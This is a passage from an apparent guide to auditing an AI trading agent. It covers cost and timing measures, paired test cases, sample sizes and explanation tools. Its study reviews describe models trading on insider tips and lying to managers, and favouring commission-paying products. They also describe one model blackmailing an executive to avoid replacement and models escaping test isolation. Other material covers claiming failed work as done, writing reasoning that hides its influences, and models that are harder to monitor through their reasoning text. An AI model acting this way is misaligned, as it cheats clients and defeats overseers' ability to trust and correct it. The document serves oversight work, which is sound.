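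Execution costs are much easier to measure than skill. The auditor compares the price when the AI agent decided to trade with the price it paid. The result for one trade is mostly noise, because news can move the price in between. But if these costs vary by 1% from trade to trade, the average over 400 trades has a standard error of 0.05%, so an average cost of 0.15% would be clear within a year. At that cost, the mandate's $30,000 limit would allow the agent to trade $20 million a year if there were no other costs. The auditor should also include orders that the broker never filled. Otherwise an agent that cancels an order whenever the price moves against it would appear to have lower costs than it does.

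High turnover is harder to judge, since an agent may have good reasons to reverse a trade. The auditor can look for round trips, where the agent buys back what it sold a few days earlier, and check who received the commissions. The auditor also checks every broker, fund and company in the records against the manager's signed list of interests, and looks for cheaper equivalents. If the account holds $1 million in the manager's own fund at 0.6% a year when a similar fund charges 0.1%, the foundation pays an extra $5,000 a year.

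*AStockArena* (2026) tests whether trade-level checks can improve results as well as expose breaches. It applies eight checks to AI agents' trades, deletes the trades that fail, and recalculates each account. Across 12 models, every combination of checks raised the average return, and the best single check raised it by 9.29 percentage points. If the agents were losing money on most trades, deleting trades at random would also have helped, so the gains don't prove that the checks find bad decisions. The fair comparison is with deleting the same number of trades at random. The recalculation also leaves later trades unchanged, although an agent with different holdings might have traded differently.

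### Schwab's cash allocation

A check against a list of interests can miss a conflict when the investment looks prudent. Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, an automated investment service, charged no advisory fee. From March 2015 to November 2018, its portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% of clients' money in cash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Schwab moved the cash to an affiliated bank, which lent it at a higher interest rate than it paid the clients.

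Schwab told clients in its disclosures that the amount of cash came from a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology". The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) alleges that the firm's own analyses showed the allocation would make clients less money under most market conditions. According to the SEC, Schwab set the amount for business reasons and to make up for the fee it did not charge, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Schwab Pays Record $187 Million Fine in Robo-Adviser Case* (2022). A draft of the marketing materials had disclosed the fixed cash rates and the possible conflict of interest. After two critical press articles in February 2015, the firm's leaders had the draft rewritten less clearly, according to Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Brings Action Against Investment Advisers For Allegedly Misleading Robo-Adviser Clients*.

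Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, including a civil penalty of $135 million according to JD Supra, without admitting or denying the findings. Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million* (2022) reports Schwab's reply that it was proud to let investors avoid an advisory fee in return for holding some of their money in cash, and that it did not hide the revenue. Clients might well have accepted the arrangement if the firm had explained its cost.

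Suppose the foundation's AI agent keeps $1.5 million in cash at a bank that the manager's owners control. The payment accounts for $500,000, which leaves $1 million unexplained. If the bank earns three percentage points more on that $1 million than it pays the foundation, the owners gain $30,000 a year, as much as an extra 0.3% fee would bring in. If the benchmark returns four points more than the deposit, the foundation gives up $40,000 a year.

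An auditor could find this by comparing the cash held with the client's needs, and the deposit rate with the yield on government bills. The account's return would be a poor guide, because extra cash helps whenever markets fall. Schwab's clients could see the cash on their statements, but the evidence of why the firm held it was in its internal analyses. The foundation's contract should give the auditor access to such files.

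### Whether positions anticipate returns

Positions can also provide evidence of skill. A manager with useful information should hold more of an asset before it does well and less before it does badly, so the weights should have a positive covariance with the returns that follow. Mark Grinblatt and Sheridan Titman used this idea in *Performance Measurement without Benchmarks* (1993). Their measure is

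G = (1/T) · Σₜ Σⱼ (wⱼ,ₜ − wⱼ,ₜ₋ₖ) · Rⱼ,ₜ,

where wⱼ,ₜ is the weight of asset j at the start of period t, Rⱼ,ₜ is its return during that period, and k is a lag such as one year. The account's own earlier weights take the place of a benchmark.

A simpler version compares each weight with the average weight. Suppose the foundation's AI agent moves between shares and bonds as follows:

| Quarter | Weight in shares | Share return minus bond return | Gain over a constant 60% in shares |
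|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | +6% | +0.6% |
| 2 | 50% | −4% | +0.4% |
| 3 | 65% | +2% | +0.1% |
| 4 | 55% | 0% | 0 |

The average weight is 60%, so the covariance is the average of the last column, or 0.275% a quarter. Over the year the changes in weight earned about 1.1%, or $110,000. The agent put its four weights in the best possible order. A manager who ordered the same weights at random would do this once in 24 attempts, so even a perfect year of quarterly decisions is only moderate evidence of skill.

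The measure ignores any position the agent holds throughout, which removes some of the noise in the excess return. It also leaves out trading costs and anything the agent does between the dates of the lists. An agent that buys shares as they fall, like Lo's second fund, will score well until a crash.

### When regret equals covariance

In her June 2026 paper, Aldridge proposes a similar covariance for auditing strategies that the auditor cannot open. She works with costs, which for an investor are returns with the sign reversed. Regret is the amount by which the strategy's decisions cost more than a reference decision:

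Regret = Σₜ Cov(cₜ, πₜ) + Σₜ c̄ₜ · bₜ.

Here cₜ is the vector of costs, c̄ₜ is its average, πₜ is the strategy's decision (the portfolio weights), and bₜ is the average decision minus the reference decision. When bₜ is zero, regret equals covariance.

In the four quarters above, the covariance with costs is −0.275%. The year's regret against a constant 60/40 portfolio is −1.1%, so the account did better than that portfolio. This is the simplified Grinblatt–Titman measure with its sign reversed. If the agent had instead held 65% in shares on average, and shares beat bonds by five points a year, the second term would lower regret by another 0.25%. That gain requires no forecasting, so the auditor should report the two terms separately.

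Aldridge's reference is the decision that would be cheapest at average costs, with no allowance for risk. If shares have the higher expected return, that decision is to hold 70% in shares, the most the foundation allows. The AI agent can average 70% only by always holding 70%, which makes the covariance zero and the equality trivial for this account. The foundation can still use the formula with the 60/40 benchmark as the reference, as long as it calculates both terms.

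Two details could mislead an auditor who follows the paper literally. Its monitoring instructions use returns as cₜ, so profitable timing will appear as regret unless the auditor reverses their sign. The confidence interval for total regret also divides by √T, but the paper's limit theorem requires multiplying by it. Suppose the account gained 2% from timing in a year of 252 trading days, with a tracking error of 4%. The correct 95% interval runs from about −5.8% to 9.8%, but the paper's formula gives 1.97% to 2.03%, so an auditor could mistake a lucky year for near-certain skill.

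Aldridge tested the method on US share prices from 2016 to 2025, using simple rules for buying or selling based on the previous day's price movement. She knew those rules, so the test doesn't show how well the method works on a concealed strategy.

Aldridge (2026), in *Liquidity-Based Audit of AI and Algorithmic Trading Strategies*, interprets a positive covariance differently, as the mark of a strategy that buys as prices rise and sells as they fall, and so demands liquidity from other traders. She describes this as how a successful quantitative fund behaves. A positive covariance can therefore count as a loss in one audit and a sign of success in another, depending on whether c stands for a cost or a rising price. The auditor should settle beforehand what c stands for and whether the price movement comes before or after the decision.

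### Why a later paper gives half the covariance

Aldridge's later papers use the word "regret" for what a decision-maker loses by not knowing the costs in advance. Aldridge (2026), in *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance*, published in November, compares the best decision at average costs with the best decision for each actual cost, π*(c). The best decision moves away from whatever becomes expensive, so its covariance with cost is negative or zero. The paper proves that

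0 ≤ Regret ≤ −Cov(c, π*(c)).

Regret is exactly half of the upper bound if the decision rule is affine, meaning that the decision is a fixed amount plus a constant multiple of the costs. Suppose shares are equally likely to beat bonds or lag them by ten percentage points, and moving z million dollars between them carries a risk penalty of $50,000 × z². An agent that knew the outcome would move $1 million in the right direction, gaining $100,000 less a penalty of $50,000. An agent that didn't know would move nothing. The covariance is −$100,000, so the upper bound is $100,000, but knowing the outcome is worth only $50,000 because the penalty offsets half the gain.

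Now suppose there is no penalty but the mandate limits the move to $1 million. The informed agent again moves $1 million and this time keeps the whole $100,000, so regret equals the full bound. If shares were certain to beat bonds, by either five or fifteen points, the agent would make the full move either way, and both regret and covariance would be zero. The November paper proves that regret is always zero for affine rules without a penalty.

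The exact formula covers all these cases by introducing the uncertainty gradually. Let μ be the average cost and let c_s = μ + s(c − μ), so that s = 0 means no uncertainty and s = 1 means all of it. Then

Regret = −∫₀¹ Cov(c_s, π*(c_s)) / s ds.

Under an affine rule, the quantity inside the integral grows in proportion to s, so its average is half its final value. In the paper's tests with eight cost distributions, the ratio of regret to the bound was 0.500 for portfolios with only a budget constraint and between 0.550 and 0.705 for portfolios without short sales. The foundation also forbids short sales, so it can't assume the ratio is exactly one half.

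The September version of *Regret Equals Covariance* (Aldridge, 2026) gave the full covariance for affine rules with a risk penalty. This is twice the correct figure because the calculation left the penalty out of regret. A sign error also led to an answer of 1/2 in a worked example, which the November paper corrects to 1/6.

The papers are easier to reconcile side by side:

| Version | Decision in the covariance | Point of comparison | Result |
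|---|---|---|---|
| June | What the strategy actually did | A reference decision | Covariance plus the effect of the average tilt, and it can be negative |
| September | The best decision with costs known | The best decision at average costs, with any penalty left out | Minus the covariance, minus a residual |
| November | The best decision with costs known | The best decision at average costs, with any penalty included | Between zero and minus the covariance, and half of that for affine rules |

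Only the June formula uses the trades in the foundation's records. The November formula requires the decisions a perfectly informed agent would have made, so it measures the value of information rather than the conduct of the manager or its AI agent. An auditor who halved the covariance of the actual trades would be applying the result to the wrong quantity.

### What complete trade data leave unknown

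Even a perfect record of trades doesn't show why the AI agent made them. Suppose the agent sells $1 million of shares and buys a company's bonds. It may have forecast a fall in share prices, believed a false news report, or followed an instruction to help another of the manager's clients sell those bonds. The trades would look identical in all three cases. A bad price or a matching sale from the other client's account would give the auditor a reason to investigate, but if the price was fair, the auditor might notice nothing.

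The record also covers only the conditions that have occurred. One agent might buy $200,000 of shares after every 5% fall in the market, while another does the same but stops buying once the market has fallen by 20%. If the largest fall in three years is 12%, the two agents will have made the same trades. Every test in this section would give the same result for both, and the foundation would learn which one it had only once the market had fallen by 20%.

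## Testing the agent on constructed cases

An auditor can test what the foundation's AI agent would do if shares fell by 20% before it happens. The auditor writes a case in which they have fallen that far, gives it to a copy of the agent, and looks at the orders it places. A human manager who faced the same case 300 times would remember the earlier answers, but the auditor can restart the copy each time with no memory of previous runs.

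### Changing one fact at a time

A single case can be hard to judge, because competent investors may disagree about the right decision. The auditor can avoid much of this difficulty by writing cases in pairs and checking whether the decision changes when it should. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a duty from the mandate.
2. Write two versions of a case that differ in one fact relevant to that duty.
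3. Record in advance how the decisions should differ and what will count as a failure.
4. Run both versions many times with the same model version, instructions, settings and tools that the AI agent uses for the account.
5. Compare the orders, whatever reasons the agent gives for them.

To test the duty to reserve cash, the auditor gives both versions the same $10 million account, news and prices. The prices are invented because the model might remember how real ones turned out. Only one version includes the treasurer's notice of the $500,000 payment. With the notice, every run should leave at least $500,000 in cash or in bills that mature in time. Without it, the agent has no payment to prepare for and should invest the money. The auditor needs both versions because an agent that always keeps $600,000 in cash would pass the one with the notice without reading it. The auditor can also raise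 the payment to $800,000 and check whether the agent increases its reserve to match.

Language models often give little weight to facts about a client other than self-reported risk tolerance. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked GPT-4o and three models of the GPT-5.4 family to build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients. They then fitted a simpler model that predicted each portfolio from the client's characteristics. For most of the language models, self-reported risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, age and investment horizon came a distant second, and income hardly mattered. The weight was spread more evenly for the full GPT-5.4.

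Their measure of this narrowness is the sum of the squared weights, which would be 1 if only one fact mattered. If risk tolerance has a weight of 80% and four other facts have 5% each, the sum is 0.64 + 4 × 0.0025 = 0.65. GPT-4o scored 0.68 for its allocation to cash, the part of the portfolio that a coming payment should affect most. With web search, that score fell by 65%, but the score for shares rose by 16%. Any one of these portfolios might look sensible, so the auditor has to compare portfolios for many clients, or for many versions of one client, to notice the problem.

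To test the duty of loyalty, the auditor can offer the AI agent two funds that hold the same shares and charge the same 0.1% a year. In one version fund A pays the manager a commission, and in the other fund B does. The agent's choice should not depend on which fund pays. If the agent picks A in 70% of runs in both versions, it may prefer the name or whichever fund comes first in the list. If it picks A in 70% of runs when A pays and 50% when B pays, the commission has influenced it. The auditor can then make the commission-paying fund more expensive, so that choosing it without recording a reason breaches the mandate.

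The test copy should send its orders to a simulated broker and hold no passwords for the real account. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a recent incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their intended isolation and compromised other organisations' systems.

### How many runs are enough

If the AI agent fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test:

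p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Suppose the agent makes 50 decisions on each of 250 trading days a year:

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,190 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 124 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 12 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1.2 |

A test of 300 runs with no failures is compatible with two or three failures a week. One failure in the 300 would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to 1.6%. At ten cents a run, 30,000 runs would cost $3,000. That may be worthwhile for a duty whose breach could cost the foundation $1 million, but not for a rule about rounding.

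Published bounds sometimes follow a different convention from the formula above. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a test of product recommendations, models never chose a fictional brand with an unoptimised description in 1,414 trials. The paper gives an upper bound of 0.26%, while the formula gives 0.21%, because the paper's interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side and the formula puts the whole 5% on one side.

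The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which they are not if the auditor repeats a few cases many times. An agent that understands a payment notice in one format will probably understand it on the next run too, and the repeats reveal nothing about other formats. If each case has m runs and the results within a case have a correlation of ρ, the n runs are worth only about

n / [1 + (m − 1)·ρ]

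independent ones. Ten cases with 30 runs each and a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 19 runs, and the upper bound after a clean test is 14% instead of 1%.

The same problem affects the perfect scores on 32 cases that Kurz and colleagues report. If the cases were independent, these scores would put the failure rate below 9%. But the cases consist of four mandates with eight variations each, and they treat cases that share a mandate as dependent. If the mandate largely determines the result, the evidence is closer to that from four independent cases, and four successes are compatible with a failure rate above 50%.

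The auditor should write many different cases and run each a few times. The cases can vary the wording, account size, companies and order of the documents. Some repetition is useful because language models answer paraphrases inconsistently and vary even under settings that should make them deterministic, according to research that *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) reviews. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (2026) scores advice on validity, stability across runs and agreement with a transparent baseline, such as a simple rebalancing rule. Stability alone is weak evidence of good advice, because an agent can make the same mistake every time.

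Detecting a shift in how often the agent makes a particular choice takes more runs than the short formula suggests. If the agent picks the commission-paying fund about half the time, the auditor needs roughly 600 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting an eight-percentage-point shift at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a four-point shift takes about 2,450 runs of each version.

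### Experiments with conflicts of interest

The largest experiments on commissions tested recommendations of flights, not funds. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but didn't require it. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other. Each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer was tested 100 times. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

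Doing well on one test did not predict doing well on another. Claude 4.5 Opus was among the least likely to recommend the expensive flight, but in another test it failed 98% of the time to disclose that its recommendation was sponsored. The models also treated customers differently according to how wealthy they seemed. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off, as a foundation with $10 million presumably would, and to 49% of those who did not.

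In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests on ten openly available models and two from OpenAI, with 100 trials per model. The open models chose the sponsored flight 47% of the time, and OpenAI's chose it 53% of the time. When instructed to promote payday lenders, both OpenAI models did so to a customer in financial distress in all 200 trials. When the customer briefly asked for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation, the rate of choosing sponsored flights fell to 1% for the open models and to zero for OpenAI's. The foundation's manager could require such a table of costs before every fund purchase, and the auditor could run the fund cases with and without it.

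The first attempt at the replication gave wrong results because the scoring failed. The language model used to judge the replies had such a low output limit that it used up its allowance on reasoning and returned nothing. The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, although the original study implied about 65%. In a different test, the judge counted the word "sponsoring" in a model's private reasoning as disclosure to the customer, so the measured rate of concealment was 3% instead of about 96%. An auditor should keep every raw reply, read a sample by hand, and include a few deliberately bad replies to confirm that the scoring catches them. Trade orders are easier to score than prose because ordinary software can compare them with the mandate.

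Both studies measure how readily models follow a commercial hint. A manager's AI agent may not have received such a hint, but *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) found that it may not need one. So and Imas asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut a research or marketing budget of about $75,000 to $80,000. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached $9.8 million. In one version the forecast was slightly above that target, and in the other it was $30,000 below, so a cut would secure the bonus. The instructions told every model to be objective, but the model reported to the chief executive in some trials and to the board or an external auditor in others.

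Because some reaction to a shortfall may be sensible, So and Imas compared models that reported to the chief executive with models that reported to the auditor. When the bonus was at stake, the recommended cut grew by 8.1 percentage points of the budget in the first group and by 4.3 points in the second. They attribute the 3.8-point difference to loyalty. The difference narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.065), even with 5,757 trials across all versions. But the pattern disappeared when the decision concerned equipment whose cost did not affect operating income. In a follow-up, models reacted eight points more strongly when the bonus belonged to their supervisor than when it belonged to another executive (p = 0.008).

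A second experiment with 7,134 trials gave a difference of 7.8 points, but So and Imas had excluded a model whose result was strongly in the opposite direction. Including it reduced the difference to 4.2 points. Overall, the evidence suggests a small average effect, with large differences between models. Five of the eight models reacted clearly to the chief executive's bonus, while o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku did not.

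Telling the models to consider all stakeholders barely reduced the effect. An instruction that named the bonus as a conflict and forbade the model to consider it cut the reaction from 9.7 to 1.9 points. The foundation's manager should therefore name its commissions and performance fee in the AI agent's instructions and tell the agent to disregard them, and the auditor should test whether this works.

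An ordinary business goal can also distort decisions. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight models on ambiguous reports of safety problems in 3,600 trials. Adding an instruction to maximise profitability reduced the share of replies that recommended telling the board from 74% to 61%. In a further 1,800 trials across five industries, including investment management, dismissals of the risk rose by 12 points on average. The mandate requires the foundation's AI agent to alert a named person when a necessary fact is missing. The auditor could check whether the agent does so less often when it is also instructed to beat the benchmark by 2%.

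The auditor can avoid writing some cases by using ready-made sets on financial duties. Kurz and colleagues mention FiduciaryBench, which contains US conduct and planning tasks with links to their sources, and a 2025 benchmark of paired wealth-management tasks that software can score. A model's score on these wouldn't measure how well it follows the foundation's mandate or the manager's instructions, and a vendor wrote at least one of the other sets that Kurz and colleagues list.

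### The insider-trading simulation

Choosing a costly fund shows up in the account, but an agent might also break a rule and lie about it. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn tested this in *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*. GPT-4 managed a portfolio for an invented firm that badly needed profits. A colleague tipped it off about an unannounced merger, and it later had to explain its trades to its manager. GPT-4 traded on the tip in roughly three-quarters of runs, and in roughly nine-tenths of those it hid the reason from its manager, though nobody had told it to lie. How often it made such trades depended heavily on its instructions, which ranged from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging this kind of trade.

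Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, used the same scenario to compare single agents with teams of three, in which one agent gathers information, one recommends a strategy, and one trades and reports. They tested seven openly available models with four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure, and ran each combination 100 times:

| | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
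| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Misreported the reason, among runs with such a trade | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept up the story when the manager asked directly, among runs with a false report | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| All three, among all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams of models were much more likely than single models to make the insider trade, but only slightly more likely to lie about it afterwards. An auditor who tested only one model from a team could underestimate the risk, so the test should run the whole system. When the organisation's survival was at stake, teams instructed to behave ethically still kept up a false story in 80% of runs. Further training on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading, reduced this to 3%. The models were versions of Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek with 8 to 70 billion parameters, well behind the best commercial models of 2026. Another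 language model judged their replies.

Shkolnikov questions how much such results reveal about a model's intentions, since the experimenters supplied the role, the goal and the temptation. A program that decided by coin toss whether to trade on the tip and whether to admit it would also look deceitful in a quarter of runs. To separate chance from strategy, he varied only whether the manager already knew about the tip. Two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, leaned towards concealment by 33 and 13 points more when she did not know. The size of this effect depended heavily on how he worded the question. It was 59 and 25 points with positive phrasing but only 8 points and 1 point with negative phrasing, so an auditor who used a single wording could have found a large effect or a small one.

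For the foundation, the dispute over intentions matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the agent. A false report does the same harm whether the model formed the plan itself or continued a story that its instructions had started. Like the test, a real manager also gives its AI agent a role and a goal. But if removing one sentence from the instructions stops the behaviour, the manager has an easy fix.

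Newer sets of cases cover more than this one scenario. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested nine models on 477 cases in which they carried out tasks under pressure, each paired with a matching case without pressure. Deceptive reports were concentrated in cases with orders from an authority and cases with damaged tools or files. Some models claimed to have finished work that had failed. The auditor can test for this by having the simulated broker reject the order for government bills and checking whether the agent still reports that the $500,000 reserve is in place. *DecepEval* (2026) has more than 1,500 cases and sorts the conditions that may induce deception into pressure, incentive, opportunity and conflict. It criticizes earlier tests for often examining only one kind of pressure in one task, so the auditor should write cases of all four kinds.

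### Whether test results carry over to the account

All the rates above come from simulations. They show that certain models can behave in these ways, but they don't measure how often AI agents cheat clients with real money. The test cases are shorter and tidier than a real trading day, and many make the temptation to cheat obvious. Real accounts contain long stretches of routine activity, contradictory data and problems that auditors didn't think to include in their tests.

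A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Needham, Edkins and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), showed models a mixture of tests and genuine use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Recognising a test can coincide with better behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues ran a simulation in which Claude Opus 4 could blackmail an executive to avoid replacement. It did so in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

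A failure in a constructed case is therefore stronger evidence than a pass. If the AI agent buys the expensive fund because that fund pays a commission, the manager has a fault to fix, even though the case is artificial. If it never does so in 300 runs, the 1% bound applies only to similar cases under the same test conditions.

The auditor can narrow the gap between constructed and real cases by building them from the account's own log, which holds everything the agent read before a real decision. Changing one fact in that material, such as adding a payment notice, produces a test case that keeps the irrelevant details of a real one. The auditor should also rerun the material unchanged. Suppose the agent bought the more expensive of two equivalent funds in 18 of 200 real decisions but in only 2 of 200 reruns. The manager may have changed the instructions for the audit, the provider may have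 changed the model, or the agent may be treating the rerun as a test. Maier and colleagues found a similar discrepancy when GPT-4o recommended sponsored flights in 45% of trials, compared with about 71% in an earlier study. They suspect that OpenAI had updated the model without changing its name.

Unannounced samples of real decisions avoid the problem of the agent recognising a test. The auditor picks the decisions at random after the trades have settled, so neither the manager nor the AI agent could have known at the time which ones the auditor would check. If 2% of decisions improperly favour the manager, a random sample of 150 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The reviewer still has to spot it, which is easy when it involves a commission but hard when it involves an inside tip that reached the agent outside the logged channels.

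Such samples can include only situations that have occurred, so the auditor still needs a constructed case for the 20% fall. The auditor can use both methods for smaller falls. If the agent's simulated orders after falls of 5% and 10% match the orders it placed in the account, its simulated orders after a 20% fall deserve more trust, although nobody can confirm them until shares fall that far.

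## Using explanations and model internals

Constructed cases show what the AI agent does, but an auditor can't write enough of them to cover every market. An auditor who knew why the agent made its choices could predict what it would do in untested cases. Evidence about its reasons can come from the rationale it writes for a trade, the text it produces before deciding, a simplified model the auditor fits to its decisions, or the numbers inside the agent's own model.

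### The written rationale

The manager can have the AI agent write a short rationale for each trade, or the auditor can ask for one later. Both cost almost nothing. Venable's *Artificial Intelligence in Investment Management* (2025) says that being able to show the rationale for a trade is a core element of fiduciary law. Manatt's *How To Reconcile AI Opacity And Advisers' Fiduciary Duties* summarises the view of Ivor Wolk, a partner at Manatt, that advice must rest on a reasonable, independently formed basis. A manager therefore can't simply defer to what the software writes.

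An AI agent's rationale can justify a trade without showing why the agent made it. Suppose the agent puts $500,000 into fund A and correctly writes that the fund is cheap and well diversified. A reviewer might agree that the purchase was sensible. But fund B holds the same shares at the same cost, and the agent chose A because A pays the manager a commission. The rationale is useful evidence about care, because it shows that there were sound reasons for the purchase, but it is nearly worthless as evidence about loyalty, which depends on what influenced the choice.

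Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning. An auditor can measure the mismatch. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) scores tools for understanding a model by how much they help someone predict its behaviour. For the foundation, two reviewers could predict the agent's choices in 100 altered cases, with only one of them having read its rationales. If that reviewer gets 72 right and the other gets 70, the rationales have barely helped with prediction.

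The auditor can also check the facts in a rationale and report any invented ones as findings in their own right. If the agent writes that it sold a share because the company cut its dividend, the auditor can find out in minutes whether the company did so and whether the agent had read about it.

### Reasoning text

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Because the model writes this text before it decides, the text can be part of how it reaches the decision, and may therefore be better evidence than a rationale written afterwards. An auditor can read the chain of thought later only if the manager's log includes it. For an auditor's purposes, it is accurate if it mentions whatever changed the decision.

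Researchers test whether a model's reasoning text reveals what influenced its answer by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young set out to extend a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

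A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suspects that models recognise the influence and suppress it, though a short answer also has less room for an acknowledgement. In either case, an auditor who receives only the written rationale has less evidence of what influenced the model than one who can also read its reasoning.

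These percentages depend partly on how researchers count. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning text can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a commission might draw the agent's attention to fund A, and the agent might then make a genuine comparison and record it accurately. This defence doesn't help the foundation much, because its auditor is looking for the commission.

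Training a model for results can make its reasoning text less informative. Chen and colleagues found that when rewards taught a model to exploit hints, it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. An AI agent trained on past profits could similarly exploit an error in the price data while attributing its trades to company earnings.

### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning text than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra has more control over what it writes in that text and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI notes that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. But it concludes that auditors need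 techniques that don't rely on reasoning text.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of maths problem (in human working time) that the model solves half the time without writing any reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Samples in which the model followed an instruction about how to write its reasoning | 48% | 93% |

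AISI could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, although the style was compressed and more of the phrases were unclear. Customers' software receives summaries of the reasoning, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. AISI had limited time and did not test whether Astra evades monitors. It also warns that the 30.9-minute figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

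The maths result is the most worrying for a trading account. A person can choose between two similar funds in much less than half an hour. If Astra's ability extends to such choices, a commission could influence which fund it picks without leaving a trace in the text.

Reasoning text may become even less readable. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called such text a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo. Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same network layers repeatedly, so more of the work can happen without any text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. The foundation could require the manager to give notice before switching to a model with less readable reasoning,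 since the switch would weaken the audit even if the new model traded better.

### Two explanations of one bond sale

An auditor can also look for the reasons behind an agent's decisions without relying on anything the agent writes. One way is to fit a simpler model, such as a linear regression on a few variables, to the agent's inputs and trades. Another is to score how much each input contributed to a single decision. A popular tool called SHAP does this with Shapley values, an idea from game theory. It reveals the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the predicted decision.

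These scores become ambiguous when inputs move together. Suppose interest rates and bank shares have a correlation of 0.9, because banks often earn more on their loans when rates are high. One month, both rise by one standard deviation and the AI agent sells $200,000 of bonds. The auditor doesn't know that the agent follows a rule based only on interest rates, selling $200,000 of bonds for each standard deviation they rise.

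To calculate the scores, the auditor has to decide what the agent would do if one input were missing. One option is to estimate the missing input from the other. Given only the rise in bank shares, the best estimate is that rates rose by 0.9 standard deviations, which implies a sale of $180,000.

| Order in which the inputs arrive | Credit to interest rates | Credit to bank shares |
|---|---|---|
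| Rates, then bank shares | $200,000 | $0 |
| Bank shares, then rates | $20,000 | $180,000 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | $110,000 | $90,000 |

Bank shares get 45% of the credit although the agent ignored them. If the rule had used only bank shares, the two averages would swap places. An auditor would have trouble using the scores to tell these two rules apart, especially with some noise in the data.

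The other option is to replace the missing input with its long-run average, regardless of the other input's value. This correctly attributes the full $200,000 to interest rates. But the auditor has to run the model on months in which bank shares rise sharply while rates do not change, and a learned model may behave erratically in cases so unlike its training data. A dishonest manager could also write software that detects such odd inputs and returns innocent-looking outputs. Casper and colleagues warn that adversaries can exploit explanation methods to make harmful decisions look acceptable.

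It is also hard to separate the two inputs with a regression on past trades. If their correlation is 0.9, the standard error of each coefficient is about 2.3 times what it would be for uncorrelated inputs, so the auditor needs about five times as many trades for the same precision.

In a banking crisis where bank shares fell while interest rates rose, an agent following the first rule would sell bonds, and one following the second would buy them. The auditor can find out which rule the agent follows by testing it on a pair of constructed cases that differ only in the price of bank shares. Attribution scores are most useful for deciding which pairs to try first.

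### Looking inside the model

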